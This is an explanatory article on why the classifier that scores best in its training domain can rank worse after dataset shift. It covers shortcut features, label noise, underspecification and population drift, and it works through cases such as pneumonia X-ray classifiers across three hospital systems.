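# Why classifiers that perform best in their training domain can fail worst after dataset shift, and how to detect it

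## What dataset shift is and why the best classifier may change

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A chest X-ray classifier, for instance, labels an image "normal" or "abnormal", usually with a score for how likely "abnormal" is. Developers train several candidates on labelled examples, test them on further examples from the same collection, and keep the one that gets the most right. Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a classifier was trained on and the distribution of the data it is used on. For example, the next hospital may have different patients, different scanners and doctors who diagnose differently. A shift often lowers the accuracy of every candidate. Sometimes it also changes which candidate is best, so the one the developers kept does worse in use than one they rejected.

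### Training and testing inside one domain

Write x for the input and y for its correct label. Training looks for a function f whose answers f(x) come close to y. "Close" needs a measure, a loss L(y, f(x)), which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What developers would like to make small is the *risk*, the expected loss over the whole population on which the classifier will work. Nobody can compute that, since it would take every possible patient. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe the usual substitute, the *empirical risk*, which is the average loss over the n examples at hand:

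R̂(f) = (1/n) · [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Ordinary training chooses the f that makes this average smallest, which is called *empirical risk minimisation*. Using this average in place of the other assumes that future inputs come from the same population as the training examples.

Even when that assumption holds, a flexible function can overfit its training examples. It picks up accidental features of those particular images, so its error on them drops far below its error on new ones. The standard defence is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy only on that part. This estimate can be trusted because, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, it is unbiased and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of held-out examples. With 10,000 held-out images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends about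 one percentage point either way.

A *domain* is a source of data with its own statistical properties, such as a hospital, a camera, a website or a year. *In-domain (ID) accuracy* is accuracy on held-out examples from the training domain. *Out-of-domain (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on examples from a domain not used in training.

A random split protects against overfitting but not against dataset shift, because both parts of the split come from the same source and share its quirks. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples, by using differences in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol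 consumption. The held-out score would have been a good estimate of accuracy only for a population whose healthy members were all students, not for the older men the test was meant for.

More data from the same source reduces overfitting, but it would not have helped here. Another million students would only have narrowed the confidence interval around an irrelevant number. Dockès and colleagues write that dataset shift "is not a small-sample issue". They also do not recommend simpler models, the other common remedy for overfitting. They predicted smoking among participants in the UK Biobank health study, training on 90,000 people and testing on groups of the same or a different age. A flexible model beat a linear one in both cases.

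### Covariate, label and concept shift

Suppose a hospital gives its chest X-ray classifier to a second hospital. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image x and diagnosis y. Dataset shift means that this distribution differs between two domains, in this case the two hospitals. The distribution factors as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), and the usual names for kinds of shift depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

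If the second hospital has older patients, it will have more images of ageing hearts and spines, but a given image may still have the same diagnosis as before. This is *covariate shift*, in which P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. A classifier that learned the right relation across all ages can still classify the new images accurately, but one too rigid to fit more than the common cases may not.

The second hospital might instead X-ray everyone before routine surgery, so that a smaller share of its films are abnormal, but the abnormal ones look the same. This is *label shift*, in which P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Medical papers often call it prevalence shift. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists biased sampling and the season among its common causes.

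*Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x) itself. The second hospital's radiologists might count old, healed fractures as abnormal where the first hospital's did not, so the same image would get a different label. This happens in practice when medical experts redefine a disease. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, cite the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction and so changed which patients counted as having sepsis.

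What stays fixed in each definition matters as much as what changes. Label shift, for example, normally changes P(y|x) too, because by Bayes' rule a faint shadow is weaker evidence of disease where few patients are ill. But P(x|y) stays the same, so anyone who knows the new share of ill patients can use Bayes' rule to correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining, as Dockès and colleagues point out. This correction does not work when the definition of "abnormal" changes.

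Moving a classifier to a new setting tends to cause several kinds of shift at once. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that one classifier's F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.653 when it was moved to Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. (F1 combines the share of abnormal films that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) The paper offers several possible causes. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training set but 27.9% of the films at the hospital. The training images came from two types of X-ray equipment, while the hospital's images came from only one. The hospital's radiologists also had clinical information beyond the image, which can change how they label it.

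Label shift alone could account for about two thirds of the fall in F1, based on a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of abnormal films and wrongly flags 25% of normal ones. These rates are invented to match the starting score. The classifier's F1 is 0.83 when 48.4% of films are abnormal and 0.71 when 27.9% are, even though its error rates on normal and abnormal films stay the same. Something else must explain the rest of the fall. One possible cause is rib and collarbone fractures, which were frequent among the missed cases and made up 0.46% of the training examples.

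No method can cope with every shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but all the labels are swapped. Nothing in the old data or the new unlabelled pictures would reveal the change. Any claim that a classifier is robust therefore needs an assumption about what the shift does not change.

### A large fall and a changed order

How far accuracy falls after dataset shift is a separate question from whether the classifiers keep the same ranking. The invented numbers below show how three classifiers trained at one hospital might perform at two new sites.

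| Classifier | Training hospital | Hospital P | Fall at P (points) | Hospital Q | Fall at Q (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 72% | 22 | 80% | 14 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 20 | 82% | 8 |
| C | 86% | 68% | 18 | 83% | 3 |

All three classifiers score much lower at Hospital P than in training. A's score falls the most but is still the highest. At Hospital Q the falls are much smaller, but the ranking is completely reversed, and a hospital that kept A for its training score would score three points lower than with the best classifier. Someone who looked only at the size of the falls would worry about P, where A was the right choice. Picking the classifier with the smallest fall is also unreliable, since at P that is C, the worst of the three.

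Both patterns occur in real data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and ranked third on the new test set, though its accuracy matched the new leader's to one decimal place. This shift was mild by design, but studies of harsher shifts also usually find that models with higher in-domain accuracy tend to have higher out-of-domain accuracy.

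In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured directly whether models keep their order after a shift. They repeatedly trained pools of 48 neural networks on biology problems. These networks predict quantities rather than classes, but the problem of choosing among them is the same. The study computed "rank transfer", the rank correlation between the networks' errors on validation data (held-out data used for choosing a model) and on the shifted data. A value of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order is fully reversed. Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks, so validation remained a useful guide there, but it was 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks.

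In the second of those tasks, the networks trained on protein variants with below-median fitness and then made predictions for fitter ones. The network that did best on the fitter variants was typically four times as wide as the one chosen by validation and had about twice the learning rate. The network chosen by validation had a squared error of 22.92, against 20.58 for the best network in the pool. A larger validation set from the same low-fitness range would not have closed that gap, because it would still have contained none of the fitter variants.

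No single quality score can therefore rank the models correctly in every domain. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a paper on ranking models that combine vision and language, explains why. A score that gives each model one number puts the models in the same order everywhere, so if two models swap places between two domains, the score is wrong about that pair in one of them. In the table, all three pairs swap between P and Q, so any fixed ranking, including the ranking by in-domain accuracy, gets at least three of the six comparisons wrong.

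### How the order can change

The ranking of classifiers can change even if none of them has learned a false pattern. Suppose classifier D catches 95% of abnormal films and clears 80% of normal ones, while E catches 80% and clears 92%. Where half the films are abnormal, D is right 87.5% of the time and E 86%. Where one film in five is abnormal, D is right 83% of the time and E 89.6%. Label shift alone reverses the ranking, because each classifier uses a threshold to turn its scores into answers, and D's threshold suits a hospital where many films are abnormal.

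For this reason, studies often report a measure that needs no threshold, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* defines it as the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative case, here an abnormal and a normal film, in which the positive case has the higher score. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Since every pair contains one film of each kind, AUROC does not depend on the proportion of abnormal films, so pure label shift does not change it. However, a good AUROC is not evidence that the threshold suits the new hospital.

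The features a classifier uses to produce its scores are harder to correct than its threshold. A *stable feature* is a property of the input that has the same relation to the label in every domain under consideration. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training domain but is less predictive or misleading in another. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, gives the example of an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays that happens to occur with a certain disease.

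Invented numbers can illustrate that case. One classifier relies on how the lungs look and is right on 85% of films at either hospital. Another relies on the marking, which staff at the first hospital put on 95% of abnormal films and 5% of normal ones, so it is right 95% of the time there. A held-out test at the first hospital correctly puts the second classifier ten points ahead. The second hospital does not use the marking, so this classifier calls every film there normal and misses every sick patient. If 28% of the films are abnormal, its accuracy is still 72%, which might be mistaken for an ordinary decline, but its AUROC is 0.5, counting ties as half.

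Here, a "spurious" relation is one that does not hold in the next domain, which is a narrower sense than "not causal". In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) argue that causal relations are more likely than other correlations to hold after a change of hospital or scanner, which is a good reason to look for them. But as Dockès and colleagues note, a fever is useful in diagnosis whether it causes the illness or results from it.

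Definitions of a spurious correlation also differ in how much harm they require. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) calls a correlation spurious if it exists in the training data but not in the test data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for correlations that raise in-domain accuracy and lower out-of-domain accuracy. This stricter definition describes the reversal at Hospital Q. The paper also reports large parts of standard test sets on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse.

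The held-out score is therefore not enough for choosing such a classifier or judging someone else's choice. The first step is to understand how training leads a classifier to spurious features, and to study known cases where the classifier with the best in-domain score did worse than others after a shift. The next is to build a test that contains the expected change, compare the candidates on old and new data, and check for groups of cases where the top in-domain classifier does badly, since an average can hide them. These results help in weighing in-domain accuracy against robustness. Once the classifier is in use and new labels are scarce, the remaining tasks are to detect a shift, estimate accuracy without labels, and trace the cause when accuracy falls.

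## How a classifier comes to rely on features that do not carry over

Ordinary training minimises error only on the training examples, so it gives weight to any feature that predicts the label there. If a feature is spurious, meaning its link to the label does not hold after the shift, a classifier that relies on it can rank first in the training domain and still do worse than others on the new data. Wrong labels, ties between candidate classifiers and slow changes in the population can also make the ranking unreliable.

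### A shortcut that beats the stable feature

Two features are enough to show the basic mechanism. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) describes a model with a stable feature Z and a shortcut S. The label and both features take the value −1 or +1, and the two labels are equally likely. In the X-ray example, +1 would mean "abnormal", Z could be a shadow on the lung, and S could be a marking that staff add to some films. Z agrees with the label with probability (1+g)/2 in every domain. S agrees with it with probability (1+r)/2, where r varies between domains. Both g and r are correlations with the label, so a value of 1 means that the feature always agrees with it, 0 that the feature is no better than a coin toss, and −1 that it always disagrees. The errors of the two features are independent.

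A classifier that always answers with Z (the stable rule) is right with probability (1+g)/2, and one that always answers with S (the shortcut rule) is right with probability (1+r)/2. The shortcut rule has higher training accuracy exactly when r is greater than g. Li's main example sets g at 0.55 and r in training at 0.80, which gives training accuracies of 77.5% for the stable rule and 90% for the shortcut rule.

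Combining the two features would not help the classifier in this model. With Li's numbers, the training cases divide as follows.

| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable feature right** | 69.75% | 7.75% |
| **Stable feature wrong** | 20.25% | 2.25% |

When the two features agree, the best prediction is the one they share. They disagree in 28% of cases, and the shortcut is then right far more often than the stable feature. Following the shortcut every time is therefore the best policy, and no classifier that uses only these two features can exceed 90% accuracy in the training domain. In general, the features disagree and the shortcut is correct in (1−g)(1+r)/4 of all cases, while they disagree and the stable feature is correct in (1+g)(1−r)/4. The difference is (r−g)/2, so the shortcut is the better guide whenever r exceeds g.

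Practical training does not compare rules directly. It adjusts weights to reduce a smooth loss, and Li shows that the threshold stays the same. Let the classifier compute a score aZ + bS and answer with its sign, and let L(a, b) be its average logistic loss, a standard loss that charges more the further the score is on the wrong side of zero. Then

L(a, b) − L(b, a) = (r − g)(a − b)/2.

Suppose r exceeds g and the stable feature has the larger weight, so a is greater than b. The right-hand side is then positive, so exchanging the two weights would lower the loss. The ridge penalty, a multiple of a² + b² that discourages large weights, would not change. The best classifier therefore cannot give the stable feature more weight than the shortcut. Li also proves that b is strictly greater than a and that a + b is positive, so the trained classifier always gives the same answer as the shortcut.

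More data from the same source make this outcome more certain. If a developer compares the two rules by their errors on n training examples, the probability of choosing the shortcut rule is at least 1 − exp(−n(r−g)²/8). With Li's settings, that is at least 54% for 100 examples and over 99% for 600. Data from a different source can have the opposite effect, because r is then a weighted average across the training domains. If the developer added an equally large hospital where the marking was uninformative (r = 0), the average would drop from 0.80 to 0.40, which is below g, and training would favour the rule that uses the shadow on the lung.

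### When the shortcut does harm

If the shortcut's correlation with the label in a new domain is r′, the shortcut rule is right there with probability (1+r′)/2, while the stable rule keeps its accuracy of (1+g)/2. The shortcut rule is therefore worse only if r′ is below g. This condition is separate from the one that made training adopt the shortcut, and no one can tell from the training data whether it holds.

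| Shortcut's correlation in the new domain (r′) | Stable rule | Shortcut rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (as in training) | 77.5% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 77.5% | 85% |
| 0.55 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 0 | 77.5% | 50% |
| −0.30 | 77.5% | 35% |

At r′ = 0.70 the shortcut has weakened and the classifier loses five points, but it is still the better choice by 7.5 points. At r′ = −0.30 the marking is more common on normal films than on abnormal ones, and the same classifier does worse than a coin toss. The developer would have seen the same training results in both cases.

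Li also considers the case where the stable feature is perfect (g = 1). Training with a ridge penalty still gives the shortcut some positive weight, because that lowers the logistic loss a little. But the stable feature always has the larger weight, so the classifier makes no errors in any domain. When r′ is negative, the shortcut only narrows the classifier's margin. So if erasing the marking from an X-ray changes the classifier's score, the classifier uses the marking, but it won't necessarily fail in other domains.

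The exact thresholds depend on the model being simple. Real classifiers use many features, whose errors are rarely independent, and Li presents the simulations as checks on the mathematics, not as evidence about real data. Even so, whether a classifier uses a shortcut and how much harm the shortcut does should depend on different quantities in real classifiers too.

### Shortcuts that are easier to learn

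In Li's model both features are equally easy to learn, but real features are not. For example, a bright marking in the corner of a film is simpler to recognise than a faint shadow whose meaning depends on its surroundings. Neural networks tend to learn simple features first, and this *simplicity bias* can lead them to a shortcut even when a better feature is available.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the true label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different. Neither input is informative alone, but a shortcut feature predicts the label directly, though imperfectly. The paper proves that, in a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the shortcut competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it.

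According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network at the start of training learns the shortcut faster than the stable feature if the shortcut's strength in the input, multiplied by its correlation with the label, exceeds the stable feature's strength. A shortcut twice as strong as the stable feature therefore needs only a correlation above 0.5. This condition resembles Li's comparison of r with g, except that a shortcut's strength can compensate for a weak correlation.

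The effect of more data on this bias depends on which feature is more complicated. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which includes both the rule and any information still needed to recover the labels once the rule is known. In an invented example, a simple rule takes 100 bits to write down and leaves 0.5 bits per example to record, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The complex rule gives the shorter total only above 3,000 examples, where its total saving of 0.3 bits per example exceeds the extra 900 bits needed to write it down.

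If the simple rule is a shortcut and the complex one is stable, a larger training set helps. But the complex rule may instead rely on a complicated pattern specific to the hospital, and then a smaller training set would have kept the classifier from learning it. On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks switched from one feature to another in the order this account predicts.

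### Adding a spurious feature to a regression

In Li's model, the classifier must follow one feature or the other. In practice, a developer more often has a working model and considers adding one more input. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about this situation in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The theorem is about linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, with average squared error as the loss.

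The number y is a fixed weighted sum of stable features plus random error, and this relation is the same in every domain. Each spurious feature is y itself plus noise, so it is a blurred copy of the answer. The amount of blurring, α, differs between domains. Someone fits the regression in the training domain, then adds one more spurious feature and fits it again there. Theorem 1 says how the two fitted models compare:

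- The in-domain loss falls.
- The out-of-domain loss rises, provided that α has changed enough.

A new feature improves the model's best in-domain fit only if it is not an exact combination of features already in the model and its best coefficient is not zero. When both conditions hold, the feature supplies information that the model lacked.

Out of domain, the model still uses the coefficients it learned in training, so its loss is the lowest loss possible in the new domain plus a penalty for using the old coefficients. An extra feature always lowers the best possible loss, since even a very noisy copy of the answer contains some information. But the feature also adds a term to the penalty that grows with the square of the change in α². If that change is large enough, the feature increases the model's total loss.

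Let y be the sum of one stable feature and a random error, each with variance 1. A model that uses only the stable feature has a loss of 1 in every domain. Suppose a second model also uses a spurious feature equal to y plus noise, whose variance in training is also 1. The best prediction in training is then the average of the two features, which lowers the loss to 0.5. In a new domain where the noise has variance v, the second model's loss is (1+v)/4. This model relies on the spurious feature in every domain, but it does worse than the simpler model only when v exceeds 3. At v = 2 its loss is 0.75, and at v = 7 its loss is 2, twice that of the simpler model.

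*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reaches a related result for regressions with very many features. Learning a spurious correlation can lower the ordinary test loss. For example, a blue background helps to identify boats when most boats appear on blue water. But when the test data pair objects and backgrounds at random, the theoretical lower bound on the loss rises with the amount of spurious correlation the model has learned.

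These proofs show that a model that performs better in its training domain can perform worse elsewhere, even when it is fitted correctly. They do not measure how often this happens, though Teney and colleagues also report inverse relations between in-domain and out-of-domain performance on several real datasets.

### Fitting wrong labels

Models with higher in-domain accuracy usually also have higher out-of-domain accuracy, a pattern researchers call *accuracy on the line*. They call the opposite pattern *accuracy on the inverse line* or *accuracy on the wrong line*. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training examples can reverse the usual pattern.

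One explanation involves *nuisance features*, which are properties of the input unrelated to the label, such as the exact brightness of one corner of an X-ray film. Suppose a radiologist mistakenly labels a clearly normal film "abnormal". The stable features all point to "normal", so they cannot account for the label. A flexible classifier can still fit it by giving weight to nuisance features, in effect memorising that film. Inside the training domain these weights do little harm, because nuisance features vary at random and their small contributions largely cancel. If the next hospital's scanner shifts many of them in a consistent direction, the contributions add up instead.

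Sanyal and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for linear classifiers. It assumes that the shift changes only nuisance features and leaves the stable ones alone, and it needs three conditions:

- Each of the k nuisance features that the classifier uses has a weight between τ and M in absolute value.
- The shift pushes these features, on average, against the sign of their weights by at least γ.
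- The classifier's scores in the training domain are at most C, and C is no larger than kτγ, so the combined push can overcome them.

A case to which the classifier gave a positive score then gets the opposite answer after the shift with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

and σ measures the random variation of the shift in each feature. Take invented values in which every nuisance weight is 0.05, the average push is 0.3, σ is 1 and the highest score is 1. With 100 nuisance features the classifier changes its answer with probability at least 39%. With 200 the bound is 98%, although no single weight has grown. A large number of individually negligible weights is enough to ruin the classifier.

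More data may therefore not help. If 5% of labels are wrong, 1,000 examples contain about 50 wrong labels and 100,000 contain about 5,000, and a classifier must put more weight on nuisance features to fit them all. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with 300 features, only one of them informative. As the training set grew, in-domain accuracy rose with or without label noise, but out-of-domain accuracy rose only when the labels were clean and fell when they were noisy. A held-out test from the training domain can detect ordinary overfitting, but here it would have shown steady improvement even as out-of-domain accuracy fell.

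The direction of the shift also matters. In the simulations with noisy labels, higher in-domain accuracy was associated with lower out-of-domain accuracy when the shift was within 45 degrees of the direction that hurts the classifier most. As the angle approached 90 degrees, the usual positive correlation returned.

Tests on images agree with the theory about noise. The researchers trained networks to separate low from high handwritten digits, in images whose colour was correlated with the label, until the networks made no errors on the training set. In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rose together when 0% or 15% of the labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions at 20% and 25%. The researchers also trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. When the labels were noisy, the two accuracies were inversely related among models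 that fitted every training label. The relation was weakly positive among models that did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early, and positive among models trained on clean labels.

Sanyal and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations without label noise were not enough to reverse the relation in these datasets. This is compatible with Li's model, even though that model contains a shortcut and no mislabelled examples, if the stable features in the clean images predict the label almost perfectly. Li's classifier then uses the shortcut without making errors. Label noise would make the stable features less predictive of the recorded labels. If 20% of those labels are wrong at random, even a perfect stable feature agrees with only 80% of them, so g drops from 1 to 0.6. A shortcut tied to the recorded label, such as a mark made by the same doctor who wrote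 it, could then be the better predictor. A shortcut tied to the true condition would gain no advantage, because the noise would weaken it in the same proportion.

### Ties that the training score cannot break

In all the cases so far, the wrong classifier does better on the training data. The two classifiers can also do equally well, as they do in Li's model when r equals g. If both are 0.55 in training, the stable rule and the shortcut rule are each right 77.5% of the time, and comparing their accuracy on held-out data won't distinguish them, however large the test set. At a new hospital with r′ = −0.30, the stable rule is still right 77.5% of the time, but the shortcut rule is right only 35% of the time.

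*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The model it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and other chance elements of training. Two classifiers trained in the same way can therefore perform very differently after a shift, whereas they should have the same defect if the cause is a dominant shortcut. One of the possible models may handle the shift well, but the in-domain score does not show which one.

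In an epidemic model, for example, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 gives a daily growth rate of 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. The two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 40%. Even exact counts of the early cases would not show which version is right.

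D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained one image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. In-domain accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A run's in-domain accuracy was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on images corrupted in such ways, and none of the correlations was clearly different from zero.

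Ten versions of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, again differing only in the seed, showed a similar pattern. Their AUROC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that sample size alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the fifth.

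The choice that separates the models is easier to see in genetics. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants are often so highly correlated that developers keep one from each cluster, and which one they keep hardly matters within the training population. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, using different choices of variants. They trained the scores on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank and tested them on British and "non-British" groups. A standard method of choosing the variants did slightly better than the rest in the British group but no better in the non-British group. Across all the scores, the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

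Newer systems show the same spread. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech recogniser trained with six seeds. The share of words the runs got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection from a different source. Common Voice is also harder, but by the paper's calculation that accounts for only part of the increase. With a decoder four times as large, the error varied by 0.06 points in-domain and 2.66 on Common Voice across three seeds.

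Underspecification does not predict that the in-domain leader will be worst after the shift. If 50 candidates are nearly tied in-domain and their tiny differences are unrelated to their order after the shift, the leader has an even chance of being in the lower half and one chance in 50 of being last. Such differences are sometimes informative. In 30 runs of a larger image classifier, D'Amour and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.71) between accuracy on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

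The spread between runs also complicates comparisons of methods, because a developer who trains each method once may mistake a difference between seeds for a difference between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical-imaging comparisons to show that this variation raises the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

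### Small gains and drifting populations

A more complex classifier can lose its lead over a simpler one even when it uses no obvious shortcut and has no wrong labels to memorise. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argues that simple methods capture most of what can be predicted and that complex methods add small refinements. These refinements depend on fine details of the training population, which are less likely to last than its broad features.

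To measure how much the refinements helped, Hand randomly chose ten datasets from a larger collection. For each, he compared the best published result with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes by a weighted sum of the inputs. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over a baseline that assigns every case to the largest class. On one image dataset, the error rate was 76% for the baseline, 8.3% for linear discriminant analysis and 1.4% for the best method.

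Hand then tested how long one classifier's advantage over another lasted, using data on personal loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained linear discriminant analysis and a more flexible decision tree on half of the first 5,000 customers, and tested both on other customers up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its advantage began to fade at about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, and the bank could not know for certain who had repaid until they ended. By the time it had complete outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, it would have been dealing with roughly the 40,000th. The bank could therefore have started using the tree only at about the point when its advantage began to fade.

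The loan data come from one bank and show the performance of two classifiers converging, which is weaker evidence than a reversal. In *Comment*, a published reply, Friedman (2006) disputes the inference that simple methods are safer. Modern methods have a setting for *regularisation*, which limits how closely they fit the training data, so a developer can restrict a flexible method as much as a simple one. Friedman sees no general reason why the older method's built-in limits should suit a particular drift better. He also reads the ten datasets differently, because in more than half of them the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one. If a post office makes twice as many errors sorting letters, misdirected mail costs it twice as much.

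Friedman accepts that the usual way of choosing the regularisation setting goes wrong under drift. Developers normally choose the value that performs best on held-out data from the training domain, and that value will allow too close a fit if the population is about to change. In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agrees that heavier regularisation is a reasonable response, but points out that a developer who does not know how much to add has no reason to expect the modern method to perform better. He also suggests that drift may matter more in credit scoring and fraud detection than in the scientific and engineering problems Friedman has in mind.

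Friedman's objection seems right about simplicity itself. In the smoking predictions by Dockès and colleagues, a flexible model beat a linear one even on an age group absent from training, so the refinements did carry over. Hand's argument is stronger as a warning about small leads. An advantage of half a percentage point on held-out data is a poor reason to prefer a classifier if changes in the population could outweigh it before the classifier is in use.

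### What each mechanism predicts

These explanations lead to different expectations about what a developer should see when testing several candidates on old and new data.

| Mechanism | Expected pattern across candidates | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut stronger than the stable feature | Inverse relation if the shortcut weakens enough; otherwise the in-domain leader stays ahead | Errors concentrate where the shortcut misleads, in every training run |
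| Memorised label noise | Inverse relation among classifiers that fit all the noisy labels | The relation turns positive after correcting labels or stopping training earlier |
| Underspecification | Nearly equal in-domain accuracy, widely spread out-of-domain accuracy | A new seed changes out-of-domain accuracy much more than in-domain accuracy |
| Drift that erases small gains | The flexible classifier's lead shrinks towards zero | The lead depends on the time since training and returns after retraining on recent data |

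All four allow the best in-domain classifier to remain the best when the shift is mild, so a single dataset where this happens isn't evidence against any of them. A single reversal is equally hard to interpret. Suppose a developer trains classifiers A and B once each, and A beats B at the old hospital but loses to it at the new one. The cause could be a shortcut in A, memorised errors or an unlucky seed. Training each classifier several more times would help to separate these. If A still loses at the new hospital in nearly every run, the seed is probably not the cause, and the next step is to check a sample of the training labels and look at which of the new hospital's films A gets wrong.

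## Cases in which the leading classifier fell behind on new data

When a leading classifier does poorly on new data, its performance may drop sharply but still rank first, the ranking may reverse, or a gap may open between classifiers that were nearly equal in-domain.

### Pneumonia in X-rays from three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network at Indiana University. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. They give two reasons for Mount Sinai's higher rate. Most of the Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's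 reports also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

With pneumonia rates this far apart, the hospital a film came from predicts its label. A rule that ignored the image and ranked films by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861 on films from Mount Sinai and NIH together. A neural network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right on 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 99.95% of NIH films. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the film were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify its source.

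A pneumonia classifier trained on films from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one film showing pneumonia and one without it, that the classifier ranks correctly. The pooled figure is higher because in nearly three quarters of its pairs, the film with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so the classifier can rank them correctly from the hospital alone. At Indiana, which supplied no training films, the AUROC was 0.815.

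Despite this large fall, the classifier trained on both hospitals still ranked first on both the pooled films and the Indiana films. The classifier trained only on Mount Sinai films scored 0.862 on the pooled films and 0.756 at Indiana, and the one trained only on NIH films scored 0.773 and 0.725.

The reversal appears in a second experiment, for which Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every cohort, but the share of cases from each hospital varied.

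| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

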